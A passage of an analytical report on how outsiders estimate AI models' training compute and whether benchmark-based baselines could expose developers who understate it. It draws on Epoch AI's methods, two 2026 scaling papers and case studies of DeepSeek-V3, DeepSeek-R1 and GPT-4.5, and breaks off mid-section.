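For hardware, the example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI's blog post says the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. The chip's peak speed is 125 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming 30% utilization, Epoch AI gets

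2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Two of these inputs, the utilization rate and the number format, are guesses. At 50% utilization, the answer would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. OpenAI didn't name the number format, and Epoch AI assumes 16-bit because a large company would probably have used it in 2020. Doubt about the format can matter more than doubt about utilization. The MedBERT paper reports training a medical language model for a week on one V100, but not the arithmetic precision or whether the training used the chip's fastest circuits. This alone leaves a fourfold uncertainty in the compute estimate.

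Who supplied the inputs matters most to a verifier. The chip-days for ImageGPT came from OpenAI, so that estimate depends on the developer as much as any operation count does. But hardware figures can come from sources other than the developer. For GPT-4, Epoch AI used secondhand reports of the chips and the training time. For Grok-2, it combined the training time and available hardware with statements from xAI and Elon Musk, so that figure is only partly independent of the developer. A treaty body could get chip numbers from suppliers or count the chips on site.

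Operation counts are harder to make independent of the developer's own figures. If a developer releases the model, anyone can count its parameters. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* does this for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, using a public configuration file. The file implies 653 billion parameters in the model's specialised sub-networks, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. But training tokens cannot be counted so simply. A developer that wants to understate its compute can report only a third of its tokens, and the operation count will then be a third of the true figure. If every developer did this, every estimate made this way would enter the database at a third of its true value.

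### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little for either count, Epoch AI may impute the compute from benchmark scores. It used this method for several leading language models of 2024. It started by collecting scores on many benchmarks for models whose compute it considered known, such as Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4. For each benchmark it fitted a sigmoid of score against compute, then read the curve backwards. If the curve has its midpoint at m on the logarithmic compute axis, and the logit of the score rises by s for each tenfold increase in compute, then

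log₁₀(imputed compute) = m + logit(score) ÷ s

Suppose a benchmark's midpoint is 10²⁴ FLOP and s is 2. If a model with undisclosed compute scores 88%, its logit is about 2, so its imputed compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. The precision of this estimate depends on the score. Going from 50% to 51% raises the imputed compute by 5%, while going from 98% to 99% more than doubles it. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from each benchmark, so one nearly saturated benchmark cannot determine the result.

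Because methods have improved, a curve fitted to older, less efficient models would overestimate the compute used by newer ones. Epoch AI therefore kept only models that scored higher for their compute than a curve fitted to the Llama 3 family alone would predict. This was sensible because the models whose compute it wanted to estimate, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were probably more efficient than Llama 3.

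This filter is a problem for a verifier, though, because a developer that understates its compute looks efficient, so its false figure is more likely to pass than an honest figure from a less efficient developer. A curve fitted to the remaining models would then underestimate the compute of models whose developers disclosed no figure. The curve can also overestimate compute, when a developer that disclosed no figure is more efficient than every developer in the fit, as Anthropic believes it is. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家.

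To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and imputed that figure for each from the remaining models. It left out only the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in one test and the whole Llama 3 family in another.

| Left out | Recorded compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
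| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly on a scale that spans many powers of ten, but it is a poor basis for accusing a developer of concealing compute. The last column gives the ratio a verifier would calculate for a suspect model. For DeepSeek-V2, that ratio would suggest that the developer had concealed nearly four-fifths of the model's compute. Epoch AI treats the recorded figure as correct, in which case the gap reflects efficient methods or noise.

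The test also does not check whether the recorded figures, which Epoch AI calls ground truth, are correct. For the largest Llama 3 model, for instance, Epoch AI calculated the operation count from the numbers of parameters and tokens that Meta stated. If all the developers in the fit had declared only a third of their compute, every imputed figure would also be a third of what it should be, and the average error would still be 2.2.

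Epoch AI may then combine the imputed figure with other evidence about a developer's resources. Its estimate for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, combines imputation with known hardware details. Epoch AI did not impute compute for reasoning models such as o1, because they also use extra compute when answering questions and may not follow the same curve. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came later than the other models, because better methods would have made its imputed compute too high.

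### The exclusion rule and how users can break it

Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed figures from studies that relate benchmarks to compute. Users can do this by filtering on the database field "Training compute estimation method", which Epoch AI has filled in for 1,449 models.

Whether the rule applies depends on the question. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the compute thresholds in regulations. Its median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The paper uses Epoch AI's figures to count models by compute and never compares compute with scores, so imputed figures are legitimate evidence for its forecast, though they are uncertain.

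A verifier who ignores the rule when fitting a baseline will open needless inquiries. Suppose half of the models have imputed compute and therefore zero residuals. The standard deviation of all the residuals is then about 71% of the standard deviation among the other half, so a cutoff set at 2.5 standard deviations is only about 1.8 standard deviations for that half. If the residuals of honestly declared models follow a normal distribution, the share of these models above the cutoff rises from 0.6% to 3.9%.

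Imputation also erases differences in efficiency. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. An analyst who imputed GPT-5's compute from a curve through Grok 4 would have assigned both models about the same amount.

Algorithmic progress makes a baseline outdated over time. Suppose an analyst uses last year's curve to estimate the compute of this year's models whose developers did not disclose it. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress, each result will be about six times the true figure, and the baseline will appear not to have moved. A developer that honestly reports its compute for an equally modern model will then look as if it had hidden about five-sixths of it.

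The method field can hold several entries for one model, so a user who removes only the purely imputed figures will keep those that are partly imputed, such as the figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Benchmark scores can also affect a figure indirectly. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, or 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to 1.0 × 10²⁵, the figure reported for the earlier Inflection-2, because the new model did better on a range of benchmarks. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 starts from a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose own figure Epoch AI had imputed. A careful user would read the notes on each large model to see which other estimates its figure depends on.

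### Confidence grades and the fitted slope

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each model's entry as confident, likely or speculative. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, it has defined the grades as 90% intervals since June 2024: the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the recorded one. On a logarithmic scale with normally distributed errors, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so

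standard deviation = log₁₀(factor) ÷ 1.645

The attenuation formula then gives the fraction of the true slope that remains if every figure in a baseline has the same grade. The table assumes classical errors and a standard deviation of 1 for true log-compute, so about two-thirds of the models lie within a factor of ten of the middle.

| Grade | 90% interval | Standard deviation (log₁₀ units) | Share of true slope that remains |
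|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3 times | 0.29 | 92% |
| Likely | within 10 times | 0.61 | 73% |
| Speculative | within 31 times | 0.91 | 55% |

In the invented registry, where ten times the compute adds 10 points, speculative figures would scatter models around the true line with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Model E, whose developer declared a tenth of its compute, was 10 points above that line and would hardly stand out. Confident figures would add only about 3 points of scatter.

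The grades may somewhat exaggerate the errors in compute, because each grade reflects the most uncertain of three values (training compute, parameters and dataset size), although that is usually compute. The classical assumption may be too pessimistic for figures where only utilization was guessed, and it does not fit imputed figures, because their errors depend on the score.

Epoch AI's guide gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, because Epoch AI could judge the hardware and training time only roughly, from secondhand reports. The estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a factor of 31 either way gives an interval from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The bottom is slightly below the compute of Llama 2-70B, and the top is above the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a factor of 31 corresponds to 0.58, more than half the distance between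 GPT-4 and GPT-5. Ruling out the low end because GPT-4 is much better than Llama 2-70B would make the compute estimate depend on the models' scores. Epoch AI also grades the estimate inconsistently, since its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP labels it "low-precision", one step above speculative.

The top grade, "confident", has a different weakness. A figure that the developer reported directly receives it because there is little room for calculation error, but the grade doesn't measure honesty. A deliberately false figure would also be graded "confident", while an independent estimate from leaked hardware details might be graded "speculative". A treaty body that weighted models by these grades would give the most weight to the declarations it was supposed to check.

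### The search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. It used benchmark scores both to find candidates and to estimate the compute of some of them.

Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. It also looked through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. To find large models from lesser-known developers, it searched leaderboards for models that matched the weakest of three it believed to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On leaderboards for Chinese models, it used a lower cutoff, based on the performance of models known to be just under the threshold.

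This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a lesser-known developer that used 10²⁵ FLOP could easily escape notice if its model was poor. A baseline fitted to the listed models would then be too high at the top of the compute range. An honest newcomer of average efficiency would look weak, and the residual for a developer with hidden compute would be too small. The thorough review of the seven large companies limits this bias because it covered their releases regardless of score.

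The list attributes only one compute figure, Inflection-2's, to a direct report from the developer. Seven are operation counts based on parameters and dataset size. Epoch AI inferred the figures for at least four models from benchmark scores: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Eight models, including o1 and three video generators, have no figure. Epoch AI judged the video generators to be above the threshold because users preferred OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to a Meta model trained with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google had ample computing resources. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold.

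Some imputed figures can be compared with outside remarks. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted a similar remark about Claude 3.7 Sonnet into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls well inside it. This is a weak check, because the range spans a factor of nine and the remarks come from the developer.

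Performance also affects which smaller models are in the data. Epoch AI classes a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, including state-of-the-art performance. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP at the time, but only 156 counted as notable. Compute is often missing even for notable models, and 44 of 70 notable base models from 2023 had a figure. If the small models that qualify tend to be unusually good for their size, a baseline fitted to notable models will be too high for small models and too flat overall, and large models will look better for their compute than they are. The full database is the safer choice because it includes models that are not notable.

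### DeepSeek-R1: an estimate and a later disclosure

Developers rarely publish enough for anyone to test an outside estimate afterwards. DeepSeek did for R1, which it released in January 2025. It had made the model by taking an existing language model, DeepSeek-V3, and adding reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek gave no cost for this stage at first, so Epoch AI estimated the main part of it, which produced a version called R1-Zero:

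8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The 37 billion is the number of parameters active for each token. The 8 is the sum of four operations per parameter to generate a token and four to learn from it. Generating a token usually takes two operations per parameter, but DeepSeek's design doubles that. Epoch AI took the number of steps and the average length of the answers from DeepSeek's charts. It took the numbers of questions and answers per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and named them as its largest source of uncertainty. It estimated the cost at about $1 million.

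A fuller version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives 32 questions per step with 16 answers each. That is 512 answers per step, compared with the 65,536 Epoch AI had assumed. Training ran for 10,400 steps. With these numbers, Epoch AI's formula gives 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. The answers may have averaged more than the 4,000 tokens used in this calculation, but even at four times that length, the total would be less than a tenth of the estimate.

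The cost estimate was much closer. DeepSeek reported using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, or roughly 101,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that Epoch AI assumed, that is about $200,000, a fifth of the estimate. The error in the operation count was partly cancelled by a second error, in utilization. Epoch AI had assumed 23%, about the same as in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, and had dismissed figures around 5% as unrealistic. The disclosed chip-hours and the recalculated operation count imply a utilization of about 1%, or several times that if the answers were longer.

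Hardware estimates can be far off even when the number of chips and hours is known exactly. For R1-Zero, an inspector who had both figures and assumed 23% utilization would have calculated 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about twenty times the operation count at 4,000 tokens per answer. The rule that the two methods agree to within a factor of two comes from ordinary pre-training and does not carry over to reinforcement learning.

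According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the supplement to the paper's journal version put the cost of all the training that turned the base model into R1 at $294,000. Epoch AI's overall estimate of $1 million was 3.4 times too high, which is just outside the confident range and well within the likely one. The error would have had little effect on a baseline, because the base model had already taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the mistaken estimate for R1-Zero would have added only about a fifth to that. For a model that used most of its compute in reinforcement learning, the same mistake could move its point by a factor of ten or more. The chip count and hours that corrected Epoch AI's estimate were themselves declared by DeepSeek, so R1 does not provide an anchor either.

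## Two baselines fitted to public leaderboards

Researchers already fit baselines to compute figures of this quality. Two papers from February 2026 relate hundreds or thousands of leaderboard scores to training compute. Both papers aim to explain progress and help developers plan training runs, not to catch false declarations, but a verifier starting from public data would take much the same steps.

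### How much compute explains

Mertens and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked how much of the progress in language models comes from scale and how much from methods that companies keep to themselves. Their 809 models date from October 2022 to March 2025. They corrected each model's MMLU-Pro score for lucky guesses and fitted

logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period term + developer term + residual

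With this slope, ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to 69%. There are three release periods of nine to twelve months. Ten main developers each have their own term, and the others share three terms based on model size.

Compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores. Developer and release period together account for another 21%, most of it due to the developer, and the remaining 47% is unexplained. Among the 122 models from the main developers, compute accounts for 45%, and 36% is unexplained.

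The slope is much less certain at the top of the range. When Mertens and colleagues split the main developers' models at the median compute, ten times the compute added 1.10 to the logit in the lower half but only 0.47 in the upper half. A verifier that applied the overall slope of 0.79 to a large model would therefore mistake a tenfold understatement for a fourfold one. The slope may be lower in the upper half because returns to compute diminish, but noisy compute figures over a narrow range would also flatten the line, and the figures for the largest models are the least reliable.

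### Reading a tenfold understatement from one residual

Among the main developers' models, the one at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. If the residuals are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of log₁₀ 41 ÷ 2.56 = 0.63 on the logarithmic compute scale, or a factor of 4.3. Understating a model's compute tenfold adds 1 to its residual, which is only 1.6 standard deviations.

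The table shows what a verifier could expect from three cutoffs, assuming the verifier knows the true line and models with understated compute are otherwise typical.

| Apparent understatement that triggers an inquiry | Honest models flagged | Tenfold understatements caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.6% | 50% |
| 20-fold (98th percentile) | 2% | 32% |
| 37-fold (2.5 standard deviations) | 0.6% | 18% |

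If one model in a hundred has a tenfold understatement, only about one in twelve of the models flagged at the lowest cutoff would be a real case. A residual that corresponds to exactly tenfold is 3.5 times as likely for a model with that understatement as for one without it. Such a residual is a good reason to question the developer, but it is far from proof.

The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles also depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gap is 186-fold, and about 13% of honestly reported compute figures would look understated by at least a factor of ten. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics.

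The regression also leaves out reasoning models, because the data do not include the compute they use while answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. On the MIT line, a reasoning model whose compute was declared honestly could therefore look like an ordinary model whose developer declared only a tenth of the compute used.

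### Developers that look unusually efficient

Averaging over several models from one developer would normally reduce the noise. Here it doesn't help, because the developer term absorbs whatever those models have in common. Mertens and colleagues convert each term into a compute factor:

compute factor = 10^(developer term ÷ 0.79)

The factor shows how much more a developer gets out of its compute than small developers do. It is 2.3 for DeepSeek, the lowest of the ten, and about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia.

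Now suppose a developer always declares a tenth of its compute. Its true log-compute is the declared value plus 1, so

0.79 × (declared + 1) = 0.79 × declared + 0.79

The extra 0.79 goes into the developer term and multiplies the compute factor by ten, while the residuals stay the same. If DeepSeek's true factor were 2.3 and it had understated all its compute tenfold, its factor would appear as 23. That would not look odd, because 01.AI, another Chinese developer, has almost exactly that factor and Microsoft's is much higher.

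A high factor can have innocent explanations. Mertens and colleagues mention good data, fine-tuning, engineering skill and teacher models. Teacher models are as much a problem of accounting as of skill. Epoch AI leaves open whether a large model's compute should count towards a smaller model's total when the large model generates training data for the smaller one.

The factors are also least certain for some of the companies that would matter most to a treaty. The published coefficient and standard error give OpenAI a factor of 10.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 550. Anthropic's and xAI's factors are about as uncertain.

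It would be easier to detect a developer that started understating its compute than one that had always understated it by the same factor. If a developer gave honest figures for the half of its models released before a treaty and understated compute tenfold for the rest, the developer term would absorb only half of the shift. The later models would average a factor of about three above the line, and the earlier ones would average the same factor below it. A verifier could therefore use a developer's older models as a comparison group, though a real improvement in the developer's methods would produce the same pattern.

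### Where the compute figures come from

The main source of scores is the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025 for models with downloadable weights. Hugging Face tested the models itself and listed their parameter counts, but not how many tokens they were trained on. The MIT team added 87 models from TIGER Labs, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Some of those scores come from the models' developers.

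The team collected token counts by hand from release papers and model cards (the descriptions that developers publish with their models), then calculated compute by multiplying parameters by tokens by six. The compute figures therefore come mostly from developers' own statements. Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of an existing base model, and the team gave these the base model's token count, so the counts for 770 entries came from only 211 base models.

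If a developer understates the tokens for one popular base model, all its descendants will look more efficient than they are. Removing only one of them from the fit would reveal little because the others rely on the same false figure, so a verifier would have to remove the whole family.

The team found no disclosed figures for 16 large proprietary models, so it used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, the website of Alan D. Thompson (not the Neil Thompson of the MIT paper). Alan Thompson (2026) lists prices, chip supply, rumours and private contacts among his evidence. He estimated that xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4 had about 3 trillion parameters each, months before Elon Musk gave the same number.

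But the estimates have two weaknesses as data for a baseline. Thompson judges the size of a model and its training partly from jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro scores, so the compute figures are partly imputed from the scores that the regression is meant to explain. He also starts his token estimates from a ratio of tokens to parameters, so errors in parameters carry over into tokens. He says that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means 1 to 3 trillion. If the ratio stays fixed, compute rises with the square of the parameters, so that threefold range becomes a ninefold range in compute.

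### GPT-4.5 and the hardware available for it

One of the 16 is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4.0 × 10^27. This figure can be compared with evidence about hardware.

To work out what OpenAI spent on the model, Epoch AI estimated that training used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. These are 10th and 90th percentiles, which it based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. An H100 can perform at most about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Taking the upper end of both ranges and assuming, impossibly, that every chip ran at full speed throughout gives

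100,000 × 165 × 86,400 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ = 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The MIT figure is 2.8 times this. The excess is much larger under realistic assumptions.

| Basis for GPT-4.5's training compute | FLOP | MIT figure ÷ this figure |
|---|---|---|
| Upper ends, full speed | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 |
| Upper ends, 40% utilization | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 7 |
| Geometric middle of both ranges, 40% utilization | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 15 |
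| Lower ends, 40% utilization | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 32 |

Faster 8-bit arithmetic would double the ceiling, but it would still be too low. More chips could close the gap. The percentiles are not hard limits, and OpenAI trained the model across several clusters, according to *GPT 4.5*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website. But performing 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 165 days at 40% utilization would take about 700,000 H100s. Using them would cost $4.2 billion even at $1.50 per chip-hour, the low end of Epoch AI's price range. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and training compute in 2024.

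The excess may come from counting the wrong parameters. The *Models Table* on LifeArchitect.ai lists total parameters even for mixture-of-experts models, but the compute formula requires the active count. The table currently lists GPT-4.5 at 4.5 trillion parameters, so 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP implies about 150 trillion training tokens, more than four times the 33 trillion that Thompson lists for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was released over a year later. The *GPT-4.5* post in Interconnects, an AI newsletter, describes GPT-4 as having over a trillion total parameters but only about 200 billion active ones. If GPT-4.5 has a similar fivefold ratio of total to active parameters, the MIT figure would fall to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The newsletter also cites estimates that GPT-4.5 took about ten times the compute of GPT-4, which would be roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right.

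Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵, which Epoch apparently imputed from benchmark scores. The two published figures differ by a factor of 62. If the middle of the hardware range is right, the imputed figure is a quarter of the true one, because imputation assumes average efficiency and GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its compute.

The error affects one of the paper's main conclusions. The logit of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2-70B to GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the sample. Mertens and colleagues attribute a rise of 2.9 to compute, which is more than the whole increase. With 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5 and the same slope, compute would account for about 2.0. It would still be the largest cause of the improvement, but it would no longer explain all of it.

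### The rerun without the 16 models

Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the LifeArchitect.ai figures are very uncertain. They kept these figures to avoid losing important models, and repeated the analysis with only the other 793 models. The main patterns held, and scale was still the main source of progress among the best models.

The rerun shows that the paper's broad conclusion doesn't depend on Thompson's estimates, which is what an economist needs to know. But a verifier needs to know how high the baseline should be at 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rerun is less informative about that because it removes the large proprietary models. The remaining token counts still come mostly from developers, so an understatement common to all of them would go unnoticed.

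The best model in the rerun, DeepSeek-V3, also has the wrong compute. The paper puts it at 10^25.8 (6.3 × 10²⁵) FLOP, about twenty times the 3 × 10²⁴ implied by its active parameters. The ratio of its total to its active parameters, 671 billion to 37 billion, accounts for nearly all of the difference. Correcting the figure would raise the model's residual by about 1.0 on the logit scale if the line stayed where it was. This error may be one reason DeepSeek has the lowest compute factor of the ten main developers. Other mixture-of-experts models in the data may have the same problem, which would make them look less efficient than they are and flatten the top of the curve.

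The rerun's breakdown of progress also contains an arithmetic error. The listed contributions to the rise from Llama 2-70B to DeepSeek-V3 add up to 1.2, but the table gives a total of 2.5, and the two models' scores imply 1.8. All of this can be found without inside information, and a treaty body should publish its baseline data so that others can make the same kind of check.

### A boundary instead of an average

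The second paper, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), fits a curve near the top of the data instead of through the middle. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pre-training compute do not exceed. The aim is to show what score a developer can expect to reach with that much compute if it then fine-tunes the model well. The paper uses about 5,000 existing results, mostly for fine-tuned versions of well-known base models, and adds its own tests of about 2,400 more models.

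The boundary is a sigmoid in log-compute. To fit it, Zhang and colleagues minimized a smoothed version of the pinball loss, which penalizes gaps on the two sides of the curve differently:

loss = 0.98 × gap for a model above the curve, 0.02 × gap for a model below it

In the fit, a point above the curve counts 49 times as much as a point equally far below, so only about 2% of the models lie above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve is at 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on MATH Level 5.

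A boundary is attractive to a verifier because it is largely unaffected by the many models that score badly for reasons unrelated to compute. It also has a known rate of false alarms, at least while methods don't change. Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, however, the boundary kept moving. In a related fit, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end.

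Zhang and colleagues would take a sudden excess of models above the old boundary as a sign of a new method, but it could equally mean that many developers had begun to understate their compute.

Understating compute, the kind of false declaration that a treaty body is looking for, distorts a boundary more than an average. It moves a model to the left on the compute axis, among weaker models and often above the curve, where each point has the most influence. Overstating compute hardly affects the boundary, because it moves a model to the right, where it will usually lie below the curve.

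In the invented registry of five models, when only E's developer declared a tenth of its compute, least squares still left E with a residual of 5.9 points. A straight 98% boundary through the same data would instead run from A to E, leaving E with a residual of zero. B, C and D, whose developers declared their compute accurately, would lie 3 to 10 points below it. The boundary would return to the true line only if each of the other four compute levels had about 25 accurately declared models instead of one.

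Zhang and colleagues chose a quantile because it resists isolated outliers better than a maximum does. Their example is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2-1B that scored 83% on the benchmark BBH, while the next-best version scored 36%. A curve through the best scores would have followed that model. With hundreds of models at the same compute, one outlier barely moves the 98% boundary. But with fewer than 50, the 98th percentile is the best score. Few models are trained with the most compute, so one false declaration could set the boundary there, and two could mask each other even more easily than in a least-squares fit.

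A quantile also gives little protection against a false compute figure for a popular base model. Versions of Llama 3-8B account for 633 of the leaderboard results in the paper's count, and all of them share one compute figure. In the first quarter of 2025, versions of Qwen2.5-14B made up about a sixth of the results from commonly used base models. If the figure for such a model were too low, far more than 2% of the data would shift toward lower compute, and the boundary would shift with it.

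Zhang and colleagues also recovered nearly the same boundary for about 20% of the evaluation cost by selecting the most informative models to test. The selection depends partly on compute figures and starts with models at both ends of the compute range. For a treaty body, this would make testing cheaper but give each declared figure more influence, especially at the top of the range.

The data for closed models came from Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis (a company that tests AI models) and LifeArchitect.ai. Scores on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rose clearly with compute, but scores on two mathematics benchmarks did not. A verifier would have to remove the imputed figures before using such a fit.

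### Models without token counts

Fitting the boundary requires knowing each model's compute. *A cross-benchmark shift test applied to AIME-2025 scores*, an independent reproduction of part of the paper, counts 4,576 leaderboard results in the released data, of which 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. The fitting procedure drops the other 913, or 20%.

Dropping models is better than imputing their compute, because imputed values would add false agreement to the data. Dropping them is harmless if they resemble the rest, but a boundary depends on few models. About 73 of the 3,663 results should lie above this one, and there are twelve times as many dropped results. If even a tenth of the dropped results combined high scores with low compute, they could more than double the number above the boundary.

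The direction of the bias depends on why developers kept quiet. If the silent developers have unusually efficient methods, the boundary is too low, and an honest newcomer with similar methods will look suspicious. If they are less efficient, leaving them out makes the boundary slightly too high. An analyst cannot tell which is the case from the scores alone.

Not declaring a compute figure also protects the developer, because the model's residual can't be calculated without one. A false figure would at least produce a residual that might attract attention. If a treaty requires declarations, a missing figure should be grounds for an inquiry, whatever the model scores.

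## DeepSeek-V3: testing a disclosed figure from outside

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, it published the inputs for both ways of counting training compute, so outsiders can check one count against the other. People had a reason to check because V3 did much better on benchmarks than models with similar declared compute.

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million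 chip-hours comes to $5.576 million.

DeepSeek says this cost covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.

### The dispute of early 2025

The cost became famous in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3. Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value, according to TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market*.

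The suspicion rested, in effect, on a large gap between DeepSeek-V3's performance and what its reported compute would predict. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, on about the same number of tokens. He also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that this level of capability was supposed to require clusters of closer to 16,000 chips. Epoch AI reported that people doubted the figure partly because Llama 3 70B had taken about twice the compute and performed much worse.

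Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough size for the anomaly. Epoch AI puts the Llama model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11.5 times the operation count for V3. Meta released its model five months earlier, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.1 over that period, leaving a factor of 5.5. If the Llama model were typical for its compute, the remaining gap would be about 1.2 standard deviations on the spread that Mertens and colleagues found among the main developers' models. A verifier might reasonably have asked DeepSeek questions, but the scores alone were weak evidence of concealment.

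Other doubts came from estimates of DeepSeek's hardware. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. They called the $6 million headline figure wrong because it covered only the pre-training run, but they did not argue that DeepSeek had misreported that run.

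Some press coverage missed this distinction. TweakTown's headline put training costs "in the billions", and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* compared the $1.6 billion with the $6 million. The German site heise online was more careful and quoted DeepSeek's caveat about excluded research.

Epoch AI considered underreporting implausible. It found that V3's token count was in line with other models of its size, and attributed the model's efficiency to design features that Llama 3 lacked. If anything, it thought the declared chip-hours were high for such a model.

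### Hours against operations

The consistency check compares the operations that the training required with the operations that the chips could have performed:

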